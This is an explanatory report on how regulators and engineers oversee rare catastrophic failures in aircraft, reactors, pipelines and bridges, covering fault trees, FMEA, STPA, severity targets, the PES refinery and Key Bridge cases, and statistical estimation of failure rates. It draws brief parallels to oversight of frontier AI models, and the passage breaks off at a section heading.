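# Oversight of Rare but Catastrophic Failures in Engineered Systems, and Its Use for Advanced AI

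## Rare catastrophic failures and the bodies that oversee them

Aircraft, nuclear reactors, pipelines, bridges and dams rarely fail in ways that kill many people, but all of them can. Governments therefore have public authorities that approve or set standards for designs, monitor how the built units perform in use, and order inspections, repairs or shutdowns when a fault is found. Much of this work concerns faults that have not yet hurt anyone. For example, when someone finds a crack in one engine mount, the authority has to decide whether every other mount of that kind needs inspecting, how soon, and how often.

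### Failure modes and catastrophes

The basic unit of this work is the failure mode, which the US Federal Aviation Administration's guidance for aircraft makers, *System Design and Analysis* (2024), defines as a specific way in which a system or part may fail. For example, a valve can stick open, stick shut or leak. These failures have different causes and consequences, so the valve's overall chance of failing is usually too coarse a measure to regulate by. Failure here includes malfunction as well as loss of function, so a fire warning fails if it sounds when there is no fire or stays silent during one.

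The same guidance classes a failure as catastrophic if it would cause two or more deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft. Other industries use different criteria. Nuclear analysts, for instance, count events that damage the reactor core or release a large amount of radioactive material early in an accident. Reliability engineers sometimes use the word in a much weaker sense. The textbook *Reliability, Maintainability and Risk* defines a catastrophic failure as one that is sudden and complete, which would include a light bulb burning out. From here on, this report uses the word only for failures that cause many deaths or destroy the system.

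### Rate times exposure

One piece of arithmetic underlies nearly everything a regulator does with rare failures:

expected events = rate per hour × hours of exposure

The FAA's *Monitor Safety/Analyze Data* (2023), the order its staff follow when a fault is found in aircraft already in service, explains expected values with coin tosses. The expected number of heads is the chance of heads on each toss times the number of tosses.

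Suppose a fault brings down an aircraft once every 10 million flight hours. An aircraft that flies 3,000 hours a year for 30 years accumulates 90,000 hours, and a fleet of 1,000 accumulates 90 million.

- One aircraft: 0.0000001 per hour × 90,000 hours = 0.009 crashes
- The fleet: 0.0000001 per hour × 90,000,000 hours = 9 crashes

The owner of a single aircraft faces a chance of less than one in a hundred that the part will cause a crash during the aircraft's whole life, and could reasonably never think about it. The part is no less reliable for the regulator, who should nevertheless expect nine crashes because the regulator is responsible for the whole fleet.

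This is why the FAA bases its standard for catastrophic failures on the whole fleet. Such a failure must be "extremely improbable", which the FAA defines as not expected to happen during the total operational life of all airplanes of a type. In aviation practice, this means roughly one event in a billion flight hours. At that rate, the expected number of crashes from the fault in the fleet above would be 0.09 over 30 years.

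A landing gear leg bears its loads at each landing, and an emergency pump matters only when operators need it, so their failure rates have to be per landing and per demand rather than per hour. The calculation also assumes a steady rate, or at least a fair average, which can be a poor assumption for an ageing part.

### Why rarity makes oversight hard

The imaginary fleet flies 3 million hours a year, so the fault would cause an average of 0.3 crashes a year. If crashes occur at random at that rate, the chance of having none in the first three years is about 41 percent. Three years without a crash are therefore weak evidence that the fault is absent. For many of the worst failure modes, there is even less data because no case has ever occurred.

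Nobody can run a reactor programme or an airline the way a kettle maker improves its kettles, by finding the weak switch in returned products and fixing the next batch. Measuring the accident rate would take so many accidents that they would amount to the disaster the regulator exists to prevent. Inspections that find nothing year after year also start to look like a waste of money, and an outsider cannot easily tell whether the design is sound or the inspectors looked in the wrong place.

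Regulators have to work mostly from smaller signs, such as cracks, leaks, parts that wear faster than expected, and backups that do not start when tested. In aviation, the AD Compliance Review Team's *Airworthiness Directives Process Review* (2009), written by FAA officials, industry staff and independent consultants, found that the concern that led the manufacturer or the FAA to act came in most cases from airlines' operating data.

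The risk of catastrophic failure cannot be reduced to zero. The National Academies' *Evaluation of the Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology* (2022), a review of the FAA's method for calculating such risks, notes that the only absolutely safe aircraft is one that is out of service.

### Wear-out, constant-rate and hidden failures

How a failure mode behaves over time largely settles what inspection can do about it. A car's tyres give an example of each pattern.

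Wear-out failures become more likely the more a part is used. A tyre's tread wears down with distance, for example, and a wing can develop fatigue cracks. Inspection works well for these failures because the damage usually shows before the part gives way.

A nail in the road will puncture a month-old tyre about as readily as a two-year-old one. Engineers call such a puncture a constant-rate or random failure, which *Reliability, Maintainability and Risk* defines as equally probable in each successive equal time interval. Fitting a new tyre does little to prevent it, and inspecting the tyre in the morning gives no warning of a puncture that afternoon. If the constant rate is far too high, the remedy has to be a better design, a backup or less exposure.

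The third example is a flat spare tyre in the boot, which the driver does not know about until the day of the puncture. The FAA calls a failure latent if nobody detects it and no alarm signals it when it occurs. The important measure for such a part is what the FAA calls the exposure time, the time between one moment when somebody knows the part works and the next. Checking the spare every month rather than every year shortens the exposure time.

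Hidden failures can also follow either of the other patterns. A spare tire, for example, may be flat because its rubber deteriorated with age or because of an old nail. Hidden failures seldom do harm alone. The FAA has a separate category for catastrophes caused by just two failures, either of which could go unnoticed for more than one flight.

The FAA's risk method uses two models to estimate how often a fault occurs, one for faults with a constant rate and one for wear-out. The National Academies committee judged this choice reasonable, though it criticised much else in the method.

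Backups can also fail together from a single cause. If each of two pumps fails to start once in 1,000 attempts, and the failures are independent, both will fail together once in a million. That figure is meaningless if a flood drowns both pumps or a mechanic makes the same mistake on each. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) calls this a common-cause failure, in which two or more structures, systems or components fail from a single shared cause. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) treats any set of failures as a single failure unless the applicant can show that they are independent. It also tells designers to assume that any single part may fail on any flight, however unlikely, and to make sure the result is not catastrophic.

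### Approving a design and overseeing it in use

A regulator can act before a system enters use or afterwards, and it relies on different evidence for each. According to the National Academies, the FAA's certification service does both. It approves the design of an aircraft type, then the manufacturer's ability to build to that design, then each individual aircraft. It remains responsible for the safety of the aircraft in operation.

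Design approval is based on predictions from calculations, tests, and experience with similar parts. Once the aircraft are in service, FAA engineers compare the actual failure rates with those assumed during certification. Some in-service inspections are a condition of the original approval, because the designers could meet the safety target only by assuming that someone would check a certain part at set times.

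Correction is cheap on the drawing board and expensive afterwards, when hundreds of owners are flying the aircraft for a living. Voluntary advice may not be enough at that point, and so the FAA has the airworthiness directive, a legally binding order about a type of aircraft, engine, propeller or appliance. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Airworthiness Directives* (2002), in section 39.5 of Title 14, the FAA issues one when it finds two things:

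1. an unsafe condition exists in the product; and
2. other products built to the same design are likely to have that condition already "or develop" it.

The second part of the test separates faults common to an aircraft type from damage to a single aircraft. If a baggage truck dents a fuselage, that aircraft needs repair, but others of the same type are unaffected. If a fitting cracks because the designers put too much load on it, every copy of the fitting is suspect. The words "or develop" matter for wear-out failures because they let the FAA act on aircraft that have not yet cracked. Neither part of the test requires an accident or sets a numerical risk threshold. The FAA uses its in-service risk process to decide how large a risk must be for a condition to count as unsafe.

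A directive can impose inspections, operating limits or any other action needed to remove the danger. An operator who ignores it breaks the law again with each flight. But anyone may propose another way of dealing with the fault, and may use it if the FAA agrees that it gives an acceptable level of safety. According to the National Academies, only the head of the FAA can decide to ground an airplane, and the agency's engineers have no numerical threshold for doing so. The Academies' committee thought they should not be given one.

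In 2009 the FAA was issuing about 250 airworthiness directives (ADs) a year, most of them without trouble. In the spring of 2008 its inspectors checked airlines' compliance with 5,628 directives and found that they had complied with 98 percent. But doubts about one directive, on wiring in the wheel wells of MD-80 airliners, led to some 3,450 cancelled flights within a few weeks. This disruption led to the creation of the AD Compliance Review Team. The team traced the trouble to unclear instructions from the manufacturer, conflicting readings of them, poor workmanship and a few real breaches, so directives, which have legal force, need very clear drafting.

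### The other authorities and their orders

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates accidents, such as the loss of the cargo aircraft UPS Flight 2976 in November 2025, but has no regulatory power. It has issued 15,555 safety recommendations to more than 2,500 recipients since 1967, according to its *Fiscal Year 2026 Budget Request* (2025). It cannot compel recipients to comply, as the Congressional Research Service's *The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB)* points out. But Congress made it independent of the Department of Transportation in 1974, so it can criticise the FAA without answering to the department that the FAA belongs to.

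The NRC licenses reactors, and under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Orders* it can modify, suspend or revoke a licence. It can do this because of a hazardous condition, even if the operator has broken no rule. The operator normally has 20 days to answer and demand a hearing, but the NRC can make the order effective immediately if public health or safety requires it. The operator may challenge the need for immediate effect, and the NRC's staff must then show that they had adequate evidence. The order stays in force while the challenge is heard.

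The Pipeline and Hazardous Materials Safety Administration (PHMSA) regulates pipelines and can issue different orders depending on the severity of the hazard. According to PHMSA's *Selection of Administrative Enforcement Actions* (2025), the agency uses a corrective action order only when a pipeline is or would be hazardous to life, property or the environment and needs immediate correction. The order can require immediate shutdown, and PHMSA can issue it without a prior hearing if delay would probably cause serious harm. If a weakness needs attention over time, such as when a line is due for testing or repair, PHMSA can propose a safety order instead. Both orders apply to particular pipelines. PHMSA can also issue an emergency order to a whole group of operators at once, but only to the extent necessary to remove an imminent hazard.

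The Federal Highway Administration sets national standards for bridge inspections, while the states do most of the inspecting and can post weight limits or close a bridge. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission oversees non-federal hydropower dams and can order an owner to make repairs or lower the reservoir. State agencies regulate most other dams.

### Frontier AI models

A frontier AI model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability of its time. Developers and outside testers examine these models through evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do or tends to do. Oversight of frontier models is much newer than oversight of aircraft or reactors, and part of it is voluntary. Several leading developers have published safety frameworks that define capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which they promise stronger safeguards. Developers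 can also voluntarily sign the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, to help show that they meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. California's SB 53, a law signed in September 2025, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents to the state.

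## Listing the failure points and ranking them by consequence

An authority can order inspections only of parts that somebody has thought to list. An airliner or a refinery has too many parts to examine all of them with equal care, so engineers list the ways the system could fail and rank them by the harm each would do.

Aircraft designers begin by listing everything the aircraft has to do, such as stopping on a runway or holding cabin pressure, and working out how bad it would be if each function stopped or malfunctioned. The FAA calls this a functional hazard assessment. The designers then look for the parts responsible, usually with two methods that work in opposite directions.

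### From the parts up, and from the accident down

At a hypothetical depot, ships pump petrol into a storage tank. A level gauge closes the inlet valve when the tank is 90 percent full. If the petrol reaches 95 percent, a separate switch closes a second valve on the same pipe. Both valves need compressed air from the same compressor to close. An overflow could form a cloud of petrol vapour that explodes.

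In a failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), the analyst takes one part at a time, writes down each way it can fail, and follows the effect up to the whole system.

| Part | Failure mode | Effect | Who notices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level gauge | Reads too low | Filling continues until the switch stops it | The operator, when the switch trips |
| Inlet valve | Sticks open | Filling continues until the switch stops it | The operator, when the switch trips |
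| Inlet valve | Slams shut | A pressure surge can burst the ship's hose | Everyone nearby |
| High-level switch | Does not trip | None, while the gauge and inlet valve work | Nobody |
| Second valve | Sticks open | None, while the gauge and inlet valve work | Nobody |

An analyst who thought only about overflows would probably miss the slamming valve, because a valve that closes too fast doesn't overfill a tank. The table also shows the two hidden failures. But it considers only one failure at a time, and in nearly every row some other part prevents an accident.

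A fault tree starts from the accident. The analyst names one unwanted event and works back to its causes, which the FAA (1982) called the "how could it happen" approach. The branches join with "and" where several things must go wrong together, and with "or" where any one is enough. The tank overflows in either of two cases:

- the gauge reads low or the inlet valve sticks open, and the switch does not trip or the second valve sticks open; or
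- the compressor fails, so that neither valve can close.

Suppose the gauge and the inlet valve each fail once in 1,000 fills, the switch and the second valve each once in 100, and the compressor once in 10,000.

- Normal control fails: 0.001 + 0.001 = 0.002
- Backup fails: 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.02
- Both fail independently: 0.002 × 0.02 = 0.00004
- Compressor fails: 0.0001
- Total: 0.00014 overflows per fill

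At 200 fills a year, the depot should expect an overflow about every 36 years, and the compressor accounts for 71 percent of the risk. The FMEA would include the compressor only if the analyst had counted it as part of the filling system. To build the fault tree, the analyst has to ask why each valve might not close, and finds that a compressor failure could keep both open. Using valves that a spring closes when the air pressure drops would lengthen the expected interval between overflows to 125 years. The FAA's rule on single failures would bar a comparable design from an aircraft, however reliable the compressor was.

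Most analysts need both methods, and the FAA suggests taking the basic failures in a fault tree from an FMEA. The FAA also acknowledges that it is impractical to list every failure of every component in modern microelectronics. Analysts instead list failures of functions and make up for the lost detail with cautious assumptions, such as that every failure of a unit causes the bad result they are studying.

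### Accidents in which nothing breaks

The tank can also overflow with every part in working order. For example, a technician might bypass the high-level switch to test it. The operator, unaware of this, might raise the gauge's cut-off point to fit in a large delivery and rely on the switch to stop the flow. An FMEA has no row for this because no component has failed.

Systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson and John Thomas set out in a 2018 handbook, treats accidents as failures of control. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) applies this general four-stage method to an AI agent. Analysts first name the losses they want to prevent and the hazardous states that could lead to them. They then draw the control structure, showing who or what gives each command, what receives it, and what information comes back. Next, they ask how each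 command could be unsafe. Finally, they work out why a person or machine would give an unsafe command or fail to give a necessary one.

There are four ways for a command to be unsafe. For "close the inlet valve", they might look like this:

1. Nobody gives the command, because the operator expects the switch to do it.
2. The command itself does harm, because the ship is pumping at full pressure when the valve shuts.
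3. The command comes too late, or in the wrong order.
4. The command ends too soon, and leaves the valve half closed.

The resulting remedies are often cheap and rarely involve stronger parts. At the depot, they might be a ban on deliveries during tests and a warning light that shows when the switch is on bypass.

The evidence that STPA finds more than the older methods is promising but limited. Mylius cites a Google pilot in which two engineers, working part-time for five months, found defects that would probably have led the company to prevent at least four major incidents if found earlier. This is Google's own account, and it concerns the reliability of online services. STPA doesn't produce failure rates, so its users must rank what they find by the severity of the losses or get numbers from another source.

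### Severity classes and the one-in-a-billion target

For aircraft systems, the FAA ties the permitted chance of a failure to its severity. The figures are averages per flight hour.

| Class | Typical effect | Highest acceptable chance, roughly |
|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | Inconvenience | No limit |
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew, some discomfort | 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Much more work for the crew, possible injuries | 1 in 100,000 |
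| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people other than the flight crew | 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 1 in 1 billion |

The last figure comes from the certification of Concorde in the 1960s. British regulators took the rate of severe accidents at the time to be about one per million flight hours, and roughly estimated that a tenth of them came from faults in aircraft systems. They wanted the new aircraft to do better than that. Checking that all its possible catastrophic failures added up to less than the limit proved too laborious, so they assumed that there were no more than 100 and gave each an equal share:

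- Severe accidents from all causes: 1 per million hours
- Those due to systems (10 percent): 1 per 10 million hours
- Share of each of 100 catastrophic failures: 1 per billion hours

So the one-in-a-billion limit is based on a rough estimate and a convenient guess. An aircraft with 300 possible catastrophic failures, each exactly at the limit, would have three times the total risk that the British had in mind. The FAA also accepts a calculated result of up to three times the limit as "on the order of" one in a billion.

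The FAA defends the figure on the grounds that aircraft designed with it, and with the ban on catastrophic single failures, have been acceptably safe in service. It also tells applicants that the figures are not accident-rate goals, and that a calculated probability of one in a billion does not satisfy the rule if experience indicates that the failure can happen.

### Ranking structures, maintenance tasks and reactor parts

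These targets are for systems such as hydraulics and electronics. For the airframe, designers identify the principal structural elements. The FAA's *Damage Tolerance and Fatigue Evaluation of Structure* (2011) defines these as elements that contribute significantly to carrying flight, ground or pressurization loads, and whose integrity is essential to that of the whole structure. They include all structure where fatigue cracks could contribute to a catastrophic failure. The FAA's examples include pressure bulkheads, door latches, landing gear and engine mounts. However, according to AVweb, the MD-11 engine-mount bearing that failed on UPS Flight 2976 was not classified as a principal structural element.

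A part meets the definition because of what its loss would do, regardless of how likely it is to crack. The manufacturer then has to study how damage would grow in the part and set whatever inspections or replacement times are needed to prevent a catastrophe. When choosing which spots to study, engineers look for high stress and for places where an inspector would have trouble seeing a crack.

Airlines and manufacturers draw up the first maintenance programme for a new aircraft with MSG-3, a method named after the industry's Maintenance Steering Group. They put an item on the list if the answer to any of four questions is yes:

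1. Could its failure go unnoticed by the crew in their normal duties?
2. Could its failure affect safety, in the air or on the ground?
3. Could its failure seriously disrupt operations?
4. Could its failure cost a lot of money?

According to the engineering software company HBK, analysts list each item's functions, the ways each function can fail, and the effects and causes of each failure. They put each effect into one of five categories: evident safety, evident operational, evident economic, hidden safety and hidden non-safety. At the depot, the high-level switch would come under hidden safety, because it isn't used in ordinary filling. *Safety Enhancements Available by Converting MSG-2 Aircraft Maintenance Programs to MSG-3* (1999) lists the clear separation of safety from cost as one of the method's improvements over its predecessor. This separation keeps expensive but harmless faults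 from ranking above deadly ones that cost little.

Nuclear analysts have a computer model of the whole plant, essentially a very large set of fault trees, and can rank parts by changing their failure rates in the model. Vesely, Davis and colleagues defined two measures for this in *Measures of Risk Importance and Their Applications* (1983). Risk achievement worth is the factor by which total risk rises if a part is assumed to have failed, and it helps analysts decide which parts most need maintenance. Risk reduction worth compares the present risk with the risk if the part never failed, and it helps them decide which improvements are worth making. A third measure, Fussell-Vesely importance, is the share of present risk that involves failure of the part.

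With the depot's numbers, the results for three of its parts are:

| Part | Risk achievement worth | Share of present risk |
|---|---|---|
| Level gauge | 144 | 14% |
| High-level switch | 15 | 14% |
| Compressor | about 7,100 | 71% |

The gauge and the switch account for the same share of the risk today. But losing the gauge would be nearly ten times worse than losing the switch, because the depot would then depend on the less reliable switch at every fill. Ranking the parts only by their share of present risk would give no reason to look after the gauge more carefully.

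*Importance Measures Derived from Probabilistic Risk Assessments* (2000), by the NRC's independent Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, gives an example of the cut-offs in use. A part ranked high if its share of risk was above 0.5 percent and its risk achievement worth above 2, or if its share alone was above 10 percent or its risk achievement worth alone above 100. The committee called such choices somewhat arbitrary and pointed out that nobody knew how they related to the frequency of reactor damage. It also warned that a model that leaves out fires or human error will distort the ranking, and that parts that matter little individually may matter a great deal as a group. The depot is a mild example of this group effect. Losing the gauge multiplies the risk by 144 and losing the switch by 15, but losing both multiplies it by about 7,100, because an overflow is then certain at the next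 fill.

The argument over cut-offs continues. The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) has proposed ranking a pressure-holding part as less significant if it adds less than one in a million per year to the frequency of core damage. In 2025 correspondence published by EPRI, NRC reviewers asked it to explain how the method accounts for high-consequence scenarios.

### The elbow that nobody measured

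On 21 June 2019 a pipe elbow burst at the Philadelphia Energy Solutions refinery, in a unit that used hydrofluoric acid. The escaping vapour caught fire and three explosions followed, one of which threw a 38,000-pound piece of a vessel across the Schuylkill River. Five workers and a firefighter had minor injuries, and an insurance broker estimated the property damage at $750 million. The company announced within a week that it would close the refinery.

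Refinery staff measured wall thickness at 141 points on that section of piping, but none was on the elbow that burst, according to the US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board's *Fire and Explosions at Philadelphia Energy Solutions Refinery Hydrofluoric Acid Alkylation Unit* (2022). The elbow's wall was 0.322 inches thick in 1973, and the refinery's rule was to replace pipe at 0.180 inches. After the failure, the elbow measured 0.011 inches at its thinnest point.

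The original inspection planners had assumed that acid would corrode the whole section evenly, so measurements at a few points could represent the rest. But the steel in the elbow contained far more nickel and copper than the steel in neighbouring parts, and hydrofluoric acid corrodes such steel faster. If the corrosion was steady, the elbow became thin enough to need replacing in about 1994. The next elbow was still 0.306 inches thick, and at its own corrosion rate would have lasted more than 300 years longer.

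Successive owners had raised the number of measurement points from 41 in 2002 to 141 without catching the problem. More readings from sound pipe only made the assumption seem better supported. Researchers had published safe limits for nickel and copper in 2003, and the elbow contained about 17 times as much as those limits allowed, but neither the industry's guidance nor the refinery's owners required a check of every existing component. The American Petroleum Institute has since told refiners to inspect every carbon steel component and weld in the zones of such units where this corrosion occurs.

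### The bridge and the ships that outgrew it

Inspectors of the Francis Scott Key Bridge in Baltimore found its deck, superstructure and substructure in satisfactory condition in March 2021 and May 2023, and its pier protection in place and working. On 26 March 2024 the container ship *Dali* lost power and struck one of the main piers. The bridge collapsed and six road workers died. The NTSB traced the power loss to a loose signal wire.

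The inspectors were looking for deterioration. Whether a sound pier could survive a modern ship was a different question, and the bridge's owner, the Maryland Transportation Authority, had never calculated the answer. The American Association of State Highway and Transportation Officials (AASHTO) had published a method in 1991:

collapses per year = ships per year × chance that a ship goes off course × chance that it then hits the pier × chance that the hit brings down the bridge × a factor for islands or other protection

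The engineer adds up the results for every exposed pier and class of ship. NTSB's *Safeguarding Bridges from Vessel Strikes* (2025) reports a total of 0.002921 collapses a year based on recent traffic, or one in about 340 years. That is almost 30 times AASHTO's limit for a bridge of this importance, which is 0.0001 a year, or one in 10,000 years. Nearly all of the risk came from the two piers beside the shipping channel.

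A ship about a tenth the weight of the *Dali* had hit the same pier in 1980, three years after the bridge opened. The fender stopped it, with only minor damage to the pier's columns, and that may have looked like proof that the protection worked.

AASHTO recommended the calculation for older bridges, but neither AASHTO nor the Federal Highway Administration could require it, because the federal power to demand assessments covers only the traffic load a bridge can carry. The NTSB found 68 other bridges that ocean-going ships pass under and that nobody had assessed against recent ship traffic, and it urged their 30 owners to do the calculation. With a high result, the authority would have known that it needed a plan to reduce the risk, though the result alone would not have moved the piers or stopped the *Dali*.

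### Checking somebody else's list

A reviewer who receives a finished list can start by checking for omissions against another source, such as the construction drawings or a walk around the site. The FAA describes three searches of this kind. In a zonal analysis, engineers go through the aircraft one area at a time and ask what a leak or a badly routed cable could do to nearby equipment. In a particular risk analysis, they consider events from outside the system, such as a bird strike, a burst tyre or a fire. In a common mode analysis, they look for common-cause failures among parts they had treated as independent. If the list relies on samples, the reviewer should also ask what makes the unsampled parts similar to the sampled ones, and whether anyone has tested that.

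The next step is to find out who ranked each item, when, and from what data. Rankings often carry over from an old design to a new one without review. A safety engineer who has worked at Boeing recalled in AVweb that colleagues on a new version of an aircraft were ready to copy the distance between two air-data sensors from the older model. The original designers had chosen that distance, based on the bird sizes they knew of, so that one bird could not hit both sensors. The engineer checked more recent strikes and found the distance too small, and the senior designer agreed to increase it.

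Many low rankings also depend on another part working. A failure of the depot's gauge seems harmless because the switch would still work, and a failure of the switch seems harmless because the gauge is rarely wrong. The reviewer should write down which part each low ranking depends on, then rank the failure again as if that part were not there. The reviewer should also ask when someone last tested the protecting part, and under how large a load.

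## Estimating the rate of a failure that has seldom or never happened

Once engineers have listed the failures that could destroy a system, they need a rate for each. For tyres or fuel pumps, they can divide the number of failures by the hours of use. For the worst failures, that number is often zero, and the resulting rate of zero is not a useful estimate. Several other methods exist, all of which use an assumption to make up for the missing data.

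### When nothing has failed

Suppose a valve has opened correctly on all of 300 demands. It might never fail, or it might fail once in 1,000 demands and not have done so yet, but it is very unlikely to fail once in 10. By convention, statisticians look for the highest failure rate that would still leave a 5 percent chance of a record with no failures.

If the chance of failure on each trial is p, the chance of n successes in a row is (1 − p)^n. Setting that to 5 percent gives:

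- (1 − p)^n = 0.05
- n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3
- for small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so p is about 3/n

This is the rule of three. After n trials without a failure, the 95 percent upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/n, or 1 in 100 for the valve. The trials can be flight hours, landings or prompts to an AI model. The rule also gives the amount of failure-free operation needed to support a claim that the failure rate is below a given limit. The last column below uses the imaginary fleet of 1,000 aircraft, which flies 3 million hours a year.

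| Rate to support, per hour | Failure-free hours needed | One unit running nonstop | The whole fleet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 3.4 years | 4 days |
| 1 in 1 million | 3 million | 342 years | 1 year |
| 1 in 1 billion | 3 billion | 342,000 years | 1,000 years |

A single failure along the way would raise the last requirement to about 4.7 billion hours.

The rule of three gives an upper limit, which is usually well above the best guess. A draft of the FAA's *Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology (TARAM) Handbook* suggests dividing 0.693 by the total hours instead, which gives a 50 percent limit. After 3 million hours without a failure, the FAA's figure would be 1 in 4.3 million and the rule of three's would be 1 in 1 million. The FAA wants best estimates because it uses them to decide which problems to assign its limited staff to, and it tells engineers not to inflate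 them to be safe. To interpret a rate based on zero failures, readers need to know which limit the analyst used.

Both formulas assume that the trials resemble real use, that somebody would have noticed a failure, and that the trials are independent. If a technician opened the valve 300 times in a warm workshop on one afternoon, the record contains almost no evidence about how it performs in frost. Salako (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, warns that ignoring even slight correlations between test results can, in the worst case, lead to dangerously optimistic claims. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) reports that, when the other evidence is weak and the assessor makes the most cautious assumptions, further successes can even reduce confidence in a claimed rate.

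### Why testing cannot support one in a billion

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), the NASA researchers Butler and Finelli calculated how long it would take to test flight software to the expected standard of one failure in a billion ten-hour flights. At that rate, a tester would wait an average of more than a million years for the first failure when running one copy, and 114 years when running 10,000 copies.

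Engineers can test metal parts faster by overloading them. If a bracket survives twice its normal load, it will probably survive the normal one. This seldom works for software, as Littlewood and Strigini (1993) explain in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*. Software fails when certain combinations of inputs trigger design faults, and testers usually have no equivalent of load to increase.

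Another way to estimate the rate is to fix each bug as it appears and extrapolate from the improvement. Butler and Finelli tried this on data from six programs. In one of them, the chance of failure per input was 98 percent after the first fix and less than 0.1 percent after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would meet the target after 23 fixes. But at ten inputs a second, finding the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years, because the bugs that remain after long testing rarely cause failures. Littlewood and Strigini saw the same slowdown in a command and control system. Between its 40th and 130th failures, the total testing time grew nearly twelvefold, while the average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Each fix can also introduce a new fault, and most such models leave this out.

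Littlewood and Strigini also used Bayesian statistics, in which an observer starts with a belief about the failure rate and revises it as evidence comes in. If the observer starts with no opinion and the software runs for some period without failing, there is a 50:50 chance that it will run for the same period again, so a thousand hours without failure give even odds of another thousand. An observer who can test for only a thousand hours but wants even odds of a million must more or less believe in the million before testing starts. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, make the result less dependent on one person's opinion by taking a collection of starting beliefs and finding the worst-case answer among them.

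Testing can provide much stronger evidence of reliability for a system that seldom has to act. Butler and Finelli calculated that about 16 months of testing could show that software needing to respond only once a day met their target, if each test took a tenth of a second. Computers have since become much faster. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), a look back at their earlier paper, Littlewood and Strigini accept that very long simulated tests are now feasible. The doubt is then whether the simulator is faithful and would detect a wrong answer.

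Under British nuclear guidance in the early 1990s, assessors could never assume that safety-critical software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands. By the rule of three, demonstrating that rate takes 30,000 demands without a failure, which is a practical test. The proposed UK version of the EPR reactor needed a protection system that would fail no more than once in a billion demands.

### A few failures in a part that wears out

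Cracks in metal give analysts more to work with, because engineers know roughly how fatigue develops with use. They usually describe it with the Weibull distribution, in which the share of parts that have failed by age t is:

F(t) = 1 − exp[−(t/η)^β]

The characteristic life, η (eta), is the age by which 63 percent of the parts have failed. The shape, β (beta), describes how the failure rate changes with age. A shape of 1 means the rate is constant, and a shape above 1 means it rises as the parts wear out. If the shape is 4, a part that has made twice as many flights as another is eight times as likely to fail on its next flight.

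Estimating both numbers takes more failures than a regulator would want to wait for. Weibayes is a shortcut in which engineers borrow the shape from experience with the same material and calculate only the characteristic life from the fleet:

η = (sum of t^β for all aircraft ÷ number of failures)^(1/β)

The FAA's draft prints the summation sign outside the bracket, which would give a wildly wrong answer. For fatigue cracks it recommends these shapes:

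- aluminium: 4
- titanium and low-strength steel: 3
- high-strength steel: 2.2

The FAA advises counting a part as failed only when its crack is large enough to cause an accident under ordinary loads. This definition lets the analyst include the whole fleet, because a crash would be known even if the aircraft had never been inspected for small cracks. If an aircraft has a smaller crack, the analyst adds to its flight count the number of flights the crack would have needed to reach the dangerous size.

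Take a fleet of 50 aircraft with an aluminium wing fitting. Twenty have made 20,000 flights, twenty have made 30,000 and eight have made 40,000. Mechanics have found cracks in two others at 35,000 flights, and engineers think these cracks would have become dangerous after 5,000 more, so both count as failures at 40,000. Measuring flights in tens of thousands keeps the numbers small:

- Sum of t^4: 20 × 16 + 20 × 81 + 10 × 256 = 4,500
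- Divided by 2 failures: 2,250
- Fourth root: 6.89, so the characteristic life is about 68,900 flights

The chance that a surviving aircraft fails in its next 10,000 flights is the share of parts that fail in that period divided by the share that survive to the start of it. Mechanics have repaired the two cracked aircraft, which leaves 48.

| Aircraft | Flights so far | Chance that each fails | Expected failures |
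|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20,000 | 2.8% | 0.6 |
| 20 | 30,000 | 7.5% | 1.5 |
| 8 | 40,000 | 15.1% | 1.2 |
| **Total** | | | **3.3** |

If nobody looks for cracks, the owners should expect about three additional dangerous ones. An analyst who divided two failures by the fleet's 1.4 million flights and assumed a constant rate would forecast only 0.7. Using a borrowed shape of 3 instead of 4 would lower the forecast from about three to 2.3. A shape from a handbook doesn't help if the cracks come from something other than ordinary fatigue, such as one bad batch of fittings.

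The FAA gives the example of a fleet of 53 cargo aircraft, three of which had cracked wing spars. Using a characteristic life of 64,180 flights, the analyst forecast 3.2 failures before the fleet retired. All three cracks were found because fuel was leaking, so the analyst estimated that people would miss only one crack in 20, which reduced the forecast to 0.16 aircraft breaking up in flight. This factor of 20 is largely judgement. To check it, the FAA suggests applying the same calculation to the fleet's past. If the calculation predicts more than half an accident and there have been none, the estimated risk is probably too high.

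### Near misses

An analyst can estimate the rate of an accident that has never happened if its early stages have occurred. The estimate is the rate of those early stages multiplied by the probability that one of them leads to the accident.

In another of the FAA's examples, capacitors in an airliner's entertainment system had short-circuited nine times in 8.64 million flight hours, and one of the nine had burned through its metal case.

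- Short circuits: 9 ÷ 8,640,000 = about 1 in a million hours
- Short circuit burns through the case: 1 in 9
- Burn-through starts an uncontrolled fire: 1 in 20
- Fire brings down the aircraft: 9 in 10
- Crashes: about 1 in 190 million hours

The first figure is fairly solid. The second comes from one event, and the true chance could reasonably be anywhere from 0.3 to 48 percent. The third comes from a discussion among senior engineers. A note on the worksheet for the same example gives it as 1 in 4, which would make the estimated crash rate five times as high. The method therefore shifts the uncertainty from the accident to the last few steps before it, where there is least data. It also depends on crews and mechanics reporting near misses reliably. If they report only half, the estimated rate will be half what it should be, and an airline that starts to report more honestly will appear to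 be getting more dangerous.

### Multiplying through a fault tree

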